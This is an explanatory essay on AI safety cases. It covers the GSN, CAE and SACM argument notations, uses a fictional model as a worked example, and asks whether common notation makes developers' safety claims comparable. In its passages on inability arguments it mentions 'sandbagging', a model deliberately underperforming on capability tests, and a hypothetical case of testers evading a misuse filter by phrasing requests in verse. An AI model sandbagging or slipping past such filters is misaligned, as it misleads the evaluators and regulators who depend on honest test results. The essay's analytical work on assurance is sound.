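# Standard notations for AI safety cases, and whether they make developers' safety claims comparable

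## What a safety case is and what it would mean to compare two of them

In a safety case, an organisation sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and a regulator usually has to approve the document before the operator may build or run anything. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments of this kind about other properties, such as security or reliability.

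*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates interest in safety cases for AI to 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety policies. Engineers in older industries often draw the arguments in safety cases as diagrams, using one of a few standard notations. If every AI developer used the same notation, a reader might hope to compare one developer's safety claim with another's.

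### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument. The objective states what "safe enough" means for the system. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds, such as who may use the system and how long the conclusion stands. The evidence is observable material such as test results, calculations, expert judgements and records. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims and explains why the evidence gives good reason to believe them.

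*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) set out what the operator of a British offshore oil platform would have to demonstrate. Barrell was then head of offshore safety at the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The objective is that risks to the people on board are as low as is "reasonably practicable", meaning the operator may stop adding precautions only when their cost and trouble would be out of all proportion to the risk they remove. The scope is one installation and every activity on it or connected with it. The evidence includes numerical estimates of how likely major accidents are, and audits of how the operator manages safety. The argument connects these parts. For instance, the operator might explain why the refuge where the crew would shelter from a fire is good enough, given the evacuation plan.

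Without the argument, the operator has only a file of information. Barrell drew the same contrast between the earlier rules for onshore chemical plants, which required operators to supply certain information, and the offshore rules, which required operators to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. Buhl and colleagues add that the reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and that the conclusion must be about the outcome. A developer may mention that it followed a design standard or ran the best available tests, but neither can be the conclusion of a safety case.

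For an AI model, Buhl and colleagues sketch a case along these lines:

- **Scope:** a model with a trillion parameters, open over the internet to anyone with a free account, while a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer has to write a new case once better prompting, better tools or further training have pushed the model's capabilities past a stated margin.
- **Objective:** the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year.
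- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. This is an inability argument, and the authors expect most early AI safety cases to rest on one.
- **Evidence:** capability tests, reports from outside testers, expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release.

The paper offers this only as an illustration. It says early cases may have to settle for a vaguer objective or a proxy such as a capability threshold. That is understandable, because stating a figure like one in ten million per year is far easier than supporting it.

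A safety case is also different from the safety frameworks that AI developers already publish. A framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which capabilities the developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them, while a safety case concerns one system. A developer can draw on its framework in a safety case, but it then has to justify the framework's thresholds too, because showing that a model is below a threshold won't reassure anyone who doubts the threshold.

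### Why some industries gave up rule lists

Safety cases developed in industries that had relied on lists of rules. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) illustrates the older approach with the Hartley Colliery disaster of 1862, in which the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. By 1972 Britain had 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations on safety at work. Then an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976. Cullen explained that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding, so the next one is unlikely to repeat the last. British regulations of 1984 made operators of hazardous plants identify their own hazards and show that they had them under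 control. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Cullen led the public inquiry, and regulations of 1992 went further by requiring offshore operators to have a safety case that the regulator had accepted. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) records that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. Safety cases were not the only possible cause, since the regulator's offshore division also more than doubled its staff in its first year. Critics have also accused safety cases of giving false reassurance.

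The change made comparison harder. An inspector can quickly check whether each of two mines meets the two-shaft rule. Comparing two platforms takes much more work when each operator has chosen its own precautions and given its own reasons for thinking them sufficient. Cullen, who favoured the newer approach, granted that specific rules are easier to enforce and less likely to be enforced inconsistently.

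### Who would want to compare AI safety claims

Buhl and colleagues define frontier AI developers as organisations that design and train complete frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Only a handful of companies qualify, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A firm that builds a product on another company's model does not qualify, although it has good reason to care what that company's safety case contains.

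Regulators have the most obvious interest in comparison. If the law lets each developer choose its own method, the regulator has to hold quite different arguments to the same standard. Buhl and colleagues list this reliance on the regulator's judgement as a drawback of safety cases relative to fixed rules. Customers have to choose between suppliers, usually without being able to inspect how each one trained its model. As a precedent, the UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys. A developer that spends months on safeguards before a release will also want to know, for competitive reasons, whether a rival releasing a similar model next week has met the same standard.

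### What a standard can fix

"Standardising safety cases" could mean several things, and people who disagree about whether it would help sometimes have different meanings in mind. The table lists six of them.

| What the standard fixes | What two developers would then share | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Symbols, and rules for joining them into an argument | What each developer claims with them |
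| File format | A way for software to store and exchange the argument | Everything inside the file |
| Template | A partly filled argument with blanks | How each developer fills the blanks |
| Evidence report | A list of facts to disclose about each test | How good the test was |
| Development process | Activities to carry out, such as independent review | What those activities turn up |
| Threshold for acceptance | The level of risk that counts as acceptable | How each developer estimates the risk |

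The first four rows belong to an artifact standard, which fixes what a document or model must contain or look like but not how the developer does the work behind it. The fifth belongs to a process standard, which fixes the activities a developer must carry out, and often their order and rigour. The threshold belongs to neither, because it is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a government could set one without setting rules for the paperwork or the engineering. Requirements for an evidence report can look similar to requirements for a process, but it is usually possible to distinguish them. For example, a rule that developers must state how many attempts they gave a model at each task is an artifact standard, while a rule that they must give it at least ten attempts is a process standard.

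ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is a nearly pure artifact standard for assurance cases. Its second part defines a case as a record with three fields: a claim with its supporting argument, a set of evidence items, and an introductory report. Each evidence item must include its range of application, uncertainty and assumptions. The stated purpose is to improve "consistency and comparability" among assurance cases. The standard does not prescribe a notation, but an annex maps its terms onto those of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), the three community standards in use. Although the standard defines an assurance case as offering a "convincing and sound argument", it places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a developer could fill in every field correctly and still have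 a poor case. It leaves readers to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

The usual example of a process standard is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. Rushby counts 71 objectives in it for the most critical software. Its predecessor, DO-178B, had 66 for that level and only 28 for the least demanding level that had any, and it required people independent of the development team to carry out some of them. The guidelines also call for particular documents, such as plans and descriptions of the design, so they are not purely about process. But as Rushby points out, they contain no explicit argument for why these activities, taken together, make the software safe enough.

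### Three levels of comparability

"Comparable" is as loose a word as "standardised". Two safety cases can be comparable in form, meaning or strength, and cases that are comparable at one of these levels may not be comparable at the next.

**Comparability of form** means that a reader can find the corresponding parts in two safety cases. Suppose two developers each publish a case for a new chatbot. If the reader can go straight to the claim about biological weapons in both, and from there to the supporting test results, the cases are comparable in form. This is useful because the argument in a safety case can be hard to find. Rushby quotes three safety engineers, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who found in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied to work out what its argument was.

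**Comparability of meaning** requires that the same words and symbols mean the same thing in both cases. Suppose both developers claim that "this model poses no catastrophic risk". Researchers who write about AI safety cases disagree on what that would rule out. Clymer and colleagues, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, put catastrophe at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples. A model that could help someone kill 5,000 people would be a catastrophic risk by the first definition but might not be by the second. The two developers could therefore put the same sentence in the same box of the same diagram even though one was making a much weaker claim.

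**Comparability of strength** means a reader can tell which of two cases gives better grounds for its claim, or describes the lower risk. Suppose both developers now claim, with agreed definitions, that their model cannot give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One developer asked the model a hundred questions, using the version the public would use. The other trained a copy to stop refusing, connected it to search tools and had biologists work with it for a month. This extra effort to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. If both report finding no substantial help, the second developer has much better grounds for its claim.

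The two halves of that last definition can conflict. If the month of work with biologists shows that the model gives some dangerous help, the second developer will report a higher risk in its safety case than the first, and a reader who looks only at the stated risk will prefer the model that nobody examined properly. A general method for grading arguments and discounting their conclusions accordingly would help correct this, but Rushby's survey found none that is widely agreed on. Safety arguments are almost always inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion likely without proving it, and evaluating them remains largely a matter of judgement.

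Comparing the strength of two claims requires settling their meaning first, since there is little point in asking which has better support if they are different claims. Good form is less necessary. A patient reader can extract the arguments from two badly organised documents, as Wilson, Kelly and McDermid did, but a tidy layout does not show what "catastrophic" means or how hard anyone looked for problems.

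### The question and three answers to it

Nobody has settled how to write these arguments down for AI. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a UK AI Security Institute post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists among other open problems which notation works best for frontier AI and how to specify the top-level claim. If developers agreed on a notation and a set of documents, but each kept its own way of building and testing models, could a reader compare their safety claims, and at which of the three levels?

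One view is that a common notation and common documents would be enough, and that developers should remain free to choose their own development process. Another is that the claims become comparable only if developers also follow a common process. A third is that developers should standardise the claims themselves and the measurements behind them, whatever notation they use.

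## How GSN, CAE and SACM write down a safety argument

How much two developers would share by adopting the same notation depends on what its rules cover. A developer could defend the claim "Model M gives low-skilled attackers no significant help with cyberattacks in deployment D" in prose, but prose can obscure an argument, as Wilson, Kelly and McDermid found. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) add in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that the people who have to agree on a safety case may understand its argument differently.

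GSN and CAE replace the prose with a diagram, and researchers have drawn AI safety cases in both. SACM is a data model that lets software store these diagrams and translate between the two notations. The claim about Model M can be written in all three. The model, the deployment and the evidence are fictitious.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments and on engineering methods for deriving a system's requirements from its goals. Users in industry and universities agreed the first community standard in 2011, and a second version in 2018 made clarifications and small corrections. The third and current version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, maintain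 the standard and distribute it free.

Core GSN has six elements.

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how sub-goals support a goal |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Background such as a definition, or a reference to a document |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
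| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a goal or its wording, or for the choice of strategy |

The GSN standard also requires each goal to be written as a sentence that could be true or false, and each solution as a noun phrase, because a solution only points to evidence and makes no claim.

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. SupportedBy, which has a solid head, runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions that support it. It can also run from a strategy to a goal, but not directly from a strategy to a solution. InContextOf, which has a hollow head, attaches context, assumptions and justifications to a goal or a strategy. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then be supporting itself.

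The claim about Model M might look like this in GSN, with indentation standing in for the arrows:

```
G1 (goal) Model M gives low-skilled attackers no significant
          help with cyberattacks in deployment D
   in context of:
     C1 (context) Deployment D is a public coding assistant
                  with internet access and a misuse filter
     C2 (context) "Low-skilled" means no job or formal
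                  training in computer security
   supported by:
     S1 (strategy) Argument over the two ways M could help
        in context of:
          A1 (assumption) M can help attackers only by advising
             them or by carrying out steps for them
          J1 (justification) The company's threat model
             divides help in this way
        supported by:
          G2 (goal) Advice from M does not significantly
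                    help low-skilled attackers
             supported by:
               Sn1 (solution) Report of the novice trial
          G3 (goal) Steps carried out by M do not significantly
                    help low-skilled attackers
             supported by:
               Sn2 (solution) Results of the hacking exercises
```

An author who draws this is claiming that G2 and G3, if true, are enough to establish G1. The strategy S1 describes that step without changing it, so the author could leave it out. If a goal has two strategies under it, the argument needs both, and the second is not a backup for the first. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where they attach, so the definition of "low-skilled" also governs G2 and G3. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

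The diagram makes it much easier to see that the case rests on two pieces of evidence and one assumption, and readers can then question the assumption. For example, if M writes malware and the attacker runs it, it isn't clear whether that counts as advice or as a step that M has carried out.

Other parts of the argument stay in free text or never appear. The word "significant" occurs in three goals but is never defined, and "low-skilled" is defined only because the author chose to define it. The standard lists vagueness and ambiguity among the common errors in goal structures, but in a part that offers guidance. The part that contains the binding rules expressly does not prescribe good practice. The circle for the novice trial contains only a title, not how many novices took part or what they tried to do. The diagram also links the trial directly to a claim about real attackers, without explaining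 why the trial's result should apply to them.

### The four GSN extensions

The standard adds four optional extensions to this core, and each would let the developer record something more about Model M.

With the pattern extension, an author can draw an argument with blanks in it. The top goal might be "{model} gives {group} no significant help with {type of attack} in {deployment}". A solid ball on an arrow means the branch repeats as many times as necessary, a hollow ball means the branch is optional, and a solid diamond marks a choice between branches. SCSC also expects a written description of the pattern's purpose, the circumstances in which it applies and the work that remains after someone fills it in. In the standard, "template" means only a special kind of pattern that comes with a table of data to fill every blank. Most of what AI researchers call templates would be patterns in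 GSN.

The modular extension splits a large argument into modules. A firm that builds a product on Model M could cite the developer's claim G1 in its own safety case as an "away goal", which is a reference to a goal in another module. The firm would then also be asserting that its own context is consistent with the developer's. That would be false if, for example, the firm had switched off the misuse filter. An author can argue for the consistency in a separate module called a contract. A module also has an interface, which lists the goals that others may cite, with the relevant context and assumptions. The developer can publish an interface without revealing the argument behind it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides about the changes in version 3, lists protecting intellectual property as one use for this. AI developers would probably find that attractive,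 but a reader who sees only an interface cannot judge how good the hidden argument is.

The confidence extension separates the argument that a system is safe from the argument that its evidence and reasoning deserve trust. The author puts a small black square on an arrow, or on an element that refers to a document, and labels the square to point to the second argument. A square on the arrow between G2 and Sn1 might point to a paragraph on why 120 novices were enough for the trial. GSN has no scale for confidence, so two developers could attach squares to the same kind of evidence and mean different things by them.

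The dialectic extension lets authors record objections. Suppose testers find that users can get around the misuse filter by writing their requests in verse. The author can draw a dashed arrow from the testers' report to context C1 or goal G2, and put a cross through whatever the report has defeated. SCSC's slides connect this extension with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave is the lawyer who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't, and earlier versions of GSN had no symbol for such evidence.

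### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

CAE, which the British safety consultancy Adelard developed, has fewer parts. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft annex to SACM, defines them. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust and that leads directly to a claim. An argument is a rule that connects what the author already knows or assumes to the claim. A fourth kind of node, called "other", holds definitions, context and explanations that help the reader but are not part of the logic.

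CAE arrows point upwards, from the support to the claim. A sub-claim "is a subclaim of" a claim or an argument, an argument "supports" a claim, and a piece of evidence "is evidence for" a claim or an argument.

A CAE argument sits in roughly the same place as a GSN strategy. A strategy such as S1 only describes how the author has divided up the problem, while a CAE argument is supposed to contain the rule that lets the author conclude one thing from another. In practice an author could write the same words in both, and the draft annex also lets a sub-claim connect directly to a claim without an argument node. Wei and colleagues, who describe themselves as GSN's originators, regard GSN as more finely grained and point out that CAE has no modules.

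In plain CAE, the rule inside an argument node can be anything at all. Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova restricted the options in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014), which offers authors five types of step:

- **Decomposition** divides a claim into claims about parts, such as the components of a system or the ways an attack could happen.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a test version that stands in for the released version.
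- **Concretion** replaces a vague claim with a more precise one.
- **Calculation** works out the value in a claim from other values.
- **Evidence incorporation** joins a claim to evidence that directly supports it.

Each block comes with a side condition that the author also has to defend. In a decomposition, for instance, the author needs a reason to think that the parts add up to the whole. The claim about Model M then takes more steps:

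```
Claim 1: Model M gives low-skilled attackers no significant
         help with cyberattacks in deployment D
  Argument (concretion): help is "significant" if it raises the
         chance of a successful attack by 10 points or more
    Claim 2: M raises low-skilled attackers' chance of success
             in D by less than 10 percentage points
      Argument (decomposition): M can give advice or carry
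             out steps itself
        Side condition: there is no third way, and the total
             effect is no more than the sum of the two
        Claim 3: Advice from M adds less than 5 points
          Argument (substitution): the trial stands in for
                 real attacks
            Side condition: the trial's novices and tasks are
                 enough like real attackers and attacks
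            Claim 4: In the trial, advice from M added less
                     than 5 points
              Argument (evidence incorporation)
                Evidence: report of the novice trial
        Claim 5: Steps carried out by M add less than 5 points
          (further steps omitted)
```

The evidence is no better than in the GSN version, but the blocks expose two weak points. "Significant" now has a threshold of 10 points, which a reader can question. The author also now has to state and defend the claim that the trial resembles real attacks. This second point matters for AI because developers usually test a model on exercises and infer from the results what people will do with it in the world.

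A careful author could write down all of these steps in GSN, and the CAE blocks don't stop an author from basing the side conditions on wishful thinking. The advantage of the blocks is that an author who follows them can't go from a test report to a claim about the world in one step. If two developers followed them, a reader would at least know to look for the definition of "significant" in a concretion step, though the definitions could still differ.

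### A common data model

Once engineers were drawing safety cases with software, they also wanted to move them between programs. Wei and colleagues cite a survey of two decades of tools, 32 of which supported GSN. Several of the more sophisticated tools each defined their own metamodel, a formal description of GSN's elements and how they may connect, so a diagram made in one program might not open correctly in another.

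The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that publishes software standards, created SACM to solve this problem and released the first version in January 2013. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2018), a major revision numbered 2.0, names the University of York and Adelard among its copyright holders, so the organisations behind GSN and CAE both contributed to it. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal version, and a trial version of 2.4 dated September 2026. SACM originally had no symbols of its own, and Wei and colleagues recommended drawing the argument in GSN and then converting it to SACM. SACM now has its own graphical notation.

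SACM stores an argument as a set of records. Part of the GSN diagram for Model M would become something like this:

```
Claim G1   asserted   Model M gives low-skilled attackers...
Claim G2   asserted   Advice from M does not...
Claim G3   asserted   Steps carried out by M do not...
Claim A1   assumed    M can help attackers only by...
```

AssertedInference   source: G2, G3   target: G1   reasoning: S1
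AssertedContext     source: A1       target: S1
AssertedEvidence    source: Sn1      target: G2
AssertedEvidence    source: Sn2      target: G3
```

Each claim has a status label. "Asserted" is the normal case, and "assumed" means the author offers no support. Other labels mark a claim as still needing support, as true without further argument ("axiomatic"), or as defeated by a counter-argument.

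SACM can also store a vocabulary, so a developer can define "low-skilled attacker" once and have every claim refer to that definition. If two developers used the same published vocabulary, the meanings of their claims would be easier to compare. SACM leaves the definitions to each developer, so a shared vocabulary would need a separate agreement.

The other large addition is a set of records about evidence. In GSN the novice trial is a title in a circle. In SACM, OMG provides separate classes for the document and for the work that produced it:

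| SACM class | What it could record about the novice trial |
|---|---|
| Artifact | The trial report, version 2, dated 14 May |
| Activity | The trial itself, from 2 March to 10 April |
| Technique | Random assignment of novices to work with or without M |
| Participant | The outside firm that ran the trial |
| Property | 120 novices; the average difference in success rate |
| Event | A correction to the report on 20 May |
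| Resource | The location of the file |

A further class links these records, so that a reader could trace the report back to the activity, the technique and the firm. These classes give a developer a standard way to disclose how it tested a model, but SACM does not require it to do so. An artifact's version number and date are optional, and SACM sets no minimum list of facts about a test. A file can be valid if it names the trial report and leaves out everything else in the table.

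### Where the translation goes wrong

Most elements of GSN and CAE have an obvious counterpart in SACM. The table follows the mappings from Wei and colleagues and from SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*.

| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE | SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Reasoning behind a step | Strategy | Argument | ArgumentReasoning |
| Assumption | Assumption | Assumption | Claim labelled "assumed" |
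| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | ArtifactReference |
| Link between claims | SupportedBy | Is subclaim of | AssertedInference |
| Link to evidence | SupportedBy | Is evidence for | AssertedEvidence |

GSN and SACM record the links between claims in opposite directions. In GSN the arrow runs from G1 to G2, since G1 is supported by G2. In SACM the source is G2 and the target is G1, since the author infers G1 from G2. If a program copied the source and target across without swapping them, it would reverse the argument. The argument in the file would then be that M's advice does not help attackers *because* M gives attackers no significant help. The software would not detect the error, since both ends of the link are claims either way.

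Strategies are awkward to convert for a different reason. In the GSN diagram, S1 sits between G1 and the goals below it, G2 and G3. SACM links the claims directly and attaches S1 to the link as an explanation. A program that converts the diagram has to find the goals above and below the strategy, link them, and attach the strategy's text to the link. CAE's argument nodes have to be converted the same way.

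Some conversions also change the meaning. A GSN justification is the author's reason for a choice, which readers may find weak. SCSC's mapping turns it into a claim labelled "axiomatic", which SACM uses for statements that need no further support. Wei and colleagues interpret this label as meaning a well-agreed fact. The company's decision to divide help into advice and steps would therefore look more settled in SACM than it was.

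Context is even harder to convert, and researchers have disagreed about what the element means even within GSN. SCSC turns a context that explains something, such as the definition of "low-skilled", into an axiomatic claim, and a context that points to a document into a reference to that document. OMG's draft annex turns every context into an artifact. The two mappings also differ on assumptions. SCSC keeps an assumption as background to the argument, whereas OMG's draft connects it with an AssertedInference, the same link that joins a premise to its conclusion. Two developers could therefore start with identical GSN diagrams, follow different official documents and end up with different SACM files. The annex is only a draft and is not presented as a one-to-one match with GSN, but these differences show that a common format also needs an agreed method for converting arguments into it.

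### What a conformance check can find

These notations have formal rules, so software can check whether a safety case follows them. The table lists some possible changes to the GSN diagram for Model M and the result of checking each one against the core rules.

| Change to the diagram | Would the check find a fault? |
|---|---|
| Draw an arrow from strategy S1 straight to the trial report | Yes, because a strategy cannot point to a solution |
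| Make G1 support G2 as well as the other way round | Yes, because the arrows form a loop |
| Give two goals the same identifier | Yes, because identifiers must be unique within a module |
| Delete the trial report and leave G2 with nothing below it | Yes, unless the author marks G2 as undeveloped |
| Replace the trial report with an email from the chief executive | No |
| Use a trial report about an older and weaker model | No |
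| Keep assumption A1 after someone finds a third way to help attackers | No |

The first four faults are worth catching. Wei and colleagues report that some developers attach evidence directly to strategies, which leaves the reader to guess what the evidence is supposed to show. A check for missing support would also be useful on a case with several hundred goals. But the last three faults are the ones that would make the safety case misleading, and a program that checks only shapes and arrows cannot detect them. SCSC acknowledges this limit, writing that the use of GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

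A diagram can also be valid when its reasoning is bad. In the CAE version, M's advice and M's own steps each add less than 5 points, so together they add less than 10. If the author changed both fives to tens and left the total at 10, the argument would fail, because two effects of 9 points could add up to 18, but the diagram would still be valid. SACM partly solves this by letting authors write claims in a formal language as well as in English. A program could then do the addition, though it couldn't tell whether the novices in the trial resembled real attackers.

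SACM "conformance" is mainly a property of software. OMG defines it as the ability to import and export files that fit the metamodel, using the standard exchange format XMI. A tool can conform regardless of what its users write in their safety cases. If a developer says its case "conforms to SACM", a customer can therefore infer that suitable software can open the file.

Even this limited kind of conformance is uneven. gsn2x, a program for drawing GSN diagrams, is based on version 3 of the standard. Its *Standard support* page lists full support for the core and the confidence extension, and partial support for the modular extension, without interfaces or contracts. The developer has no plans to support patterns or the dialectic extension. That is reasonable for a small tool, but it means that "we use GSN version 3" can describe a safety case drawn with software that can't show objections.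 A reader who sees no dashed arrows in such a diagram might wrongly conclude that nobody had challenged the claims.

Official documents are also inconsistent. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) appeared in July 2021, two months after version 3 of the notation, but it describes version 2 and so has no way to represent challenges. It also seems to contain a mistake, because its list of the elements that a SupportedBy arrow may point to omits ordinary goals. A checker that applied this rule literally would reject the link from strategy S1 to goal G2, and would reject almost every other GSN diagram.

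## How the notations have been applied to AI systems

Researchers have written AI safety arguments in both CAE and GSN. The main proposals are sketches and templates, with blanks or borrowed results where a developer's own evidence would go. They still show how much two cases in the same notation can differ, because both notations leave researchers to choose the top claim, how to break it down and what standard of evidence to apply.

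### Four types of argument and an early sketch

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which sorts arguments by the reason they give for expecting no harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, list its four types:

- **Inability:** the system can't do the harmful thing, even with no safeguards.
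- **Control:** the system can't do it given the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system may be able to do it, but consistently behaves well and so won't.
- **Deference:** the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust.

A safety case can present an inability argument or a control argument in either GSN or CAE, and the choice of argument matters more than the choice of notation. Suppose two developers both claim that their model won't help anyone attack a power grid. A claim based on inability should still hold after a thief steals the model, but one based on control may fail because the thief can run the model without the safeguards.

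Clymer and colleagues also suggested turning safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards would take away the flexibility that safety cases exist to give developers. But rigid rules can make comparison easy, as the two-shaft rule does for mines, so anyone who mainly wants comparable claims may find the suggestion more attractive than a safety engineer would.

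The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, with its limit of one chance in ten million per year, uses an inability argument. The developer supports the top claim by claiming that the model crosses none of a set of "red lines", which are capability levels that experts consider too dangerous. The sketch's margin for later improvement covers a year of progress in prompting and in the software around the model, as well as additional training with over 10% of the computing power used in the original training run.

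### A CAE template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), developed one inability argument, about cyberattacks, in much more detail. They chose this topic because researchers already understood fairly well how an AI system might help an attacker. They used CAE because its diagrams are simpler than GSN's and they wanted readers new to both notations to be able to follow the argument.

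In outline, the template looks like this:

```
O   The system poses no unacceptable risk
  A0  Argument: divide by type of risk
    C1.X  The list of risks is complete, and the risks
          are still acceptable when added together
    C1.1  The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk
      A1  Argument: divide into familiar and new attacks
        C2.1  Conventional cyberattacks
                (risk models, then proxy tasks, then tests)
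        C2.2  Novel cyberattacks
                (monitoring, revision and response)
```

Everything above C1.1 is outside the scope of the template. The paper includes it to show where a cyber argument would fit in a full safety case, alongside similar arguments about weapons and loss of control. It also notes that C1.X has a lot to cover, since the total risk may be unacceptable even if a developer shows that each risk is acceptable on its own. According to the paper, developers are expected to support C1.X with outside assessments, including by governments, or with established methods of hazard analysis.

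The top claim contains no number. Two members of the team, Buhl and Schuett, had also worked on the sketch with the limit of one in ten million, but here the team decided that a figure would suggest a precision nobody could achieve. Developers can't yet reliably convert test scores into a yearly probability of disaster. The team acknowledges that "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. It also assumes that someone else has already decided what is acceptable, after taking the system's benefits into account.

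#### From risk models to test results

Claim C2.1 concerns known kinds of attack, so the developer can list and test for them. The developer does this in three steps.

A risk model specifies an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In the paper's example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. "Helps" has a fairly definite meaning here, which is that the system makes the non-expert as effective as someone in the next tier up, a cybersecurity apprentice.

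The developer can test only the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, instead of every possible attack. The reasoning is that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for AI systems as for people. An AI system that fails at a simple task because it clicks the wrong button might still be good at finding obscure errors in code.

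The developer can't test a model by letting it attack a power station, so it needs proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For the example above, the developer would use separate sets of tasks for finding weaknesses and exploiting them.

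In CAE terms, this is a substitution with a side claim that the tasks represent real attacks well enough. The developer could support that claim with expert opinion or with baseline experiments, in which people of known skill attempt the same tasks.

**Tests.** Finally, the developer measures performance on the tasks. It can run the model automatically, run it with a person supervising, or give it to people and see how much better they do. Different risk models may call for different set-ups. The results should show that the system doesn't raise the attacker to the next tier. One of the paper's example claims at this level is that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability discovery tasks.

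A low score supports this claim only if the developer tested the model properly, so the template also calls for evidence that the tests followed good practice. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary published with the paper, lists two problems that good practice should prevent: weak elicitation and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

The template also has a place for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For instance, a developer could record that its testers may have had too little time to find the best way of prompting the model. GSN users would need the dialectic extension to record defeaters.

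Two developers who filled in this template would produce cases that are comparable in form, and a reader could find the apprentice baseline in both. But suppose the first developer's apprentices solved 12 of 40 tasks and its model solved 9, while the second developer's apprentices solved 30 of 40 and its model solved 25. Both could truthfully write that their model scored below the apprentice baseline. If they used different tasks, the reader couldn't tell which model or which group of apprentices was better at hacking.

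#### Where the inability argument runs out

AISI considers the template "a good and indicative argument" for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Near the threshold, even a small error could make the conclusion wrong. The tests may not capture the real danger, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may be sandbagging. If the limit is 12 tasks out of 40, a model that solves one is probably safe even if the testing was mediocre, but a model that solves 11 might not be.

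AISI expects developers of more capable systems to argue that their safeguards are good enough, and to include inability claims in those arguments. A developer that relies on safeguards against misuse also has to show that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. AISI says a full case would also need claims about the organisation, such as whether it has a good safety culture and properly trained staff, and a capture-the-flag score can't support those claims.

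### The dispute over claim C2.2

The other half of the cyber argument concerns new kinds of attack. The developer can't list these in advance, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for them after release. Feakins and colleagues object to how the template handles this. They quote claim C2.2 as "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", and point out that evidence supports it directly, with no argument in between. They think this misses a core part of safety case notation, explaining why the evidence justifies the claim.

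The template's text matches their description. Goemans and colleagues write that C2.2 "is supported by three kinds of evidence". The developer has to show that it adequately monitors the system and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if it discovers new risks, and will respond to those risks effectively.

But the objection is weak as a complaint about notation, because both CAE and GSN allow evidence to support a claim directly. In GSN, a strategy can't point to a solution, so every finished branch has to end in a goal that rests directly on evidence. The goals at the bottom of Feakins and colleagues' own GSN diagram rest directly on evidence too.

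As a complaint about reasoning, it is much stronger. By monitoring, a developer may notice a new kind of attack, perhaps after someone has already carried it out. That does not show there is "no risk" of one. It could help show that the risk is acceptable, but only if the developer would stop the attack before it did too much damage. With an argument node, this part of the template might look like this:

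```
C2.2  Novel attacks using the system pose no unacceptable risk
  Argument: the developer would stop a novel attack before
            it did unacceptable damage
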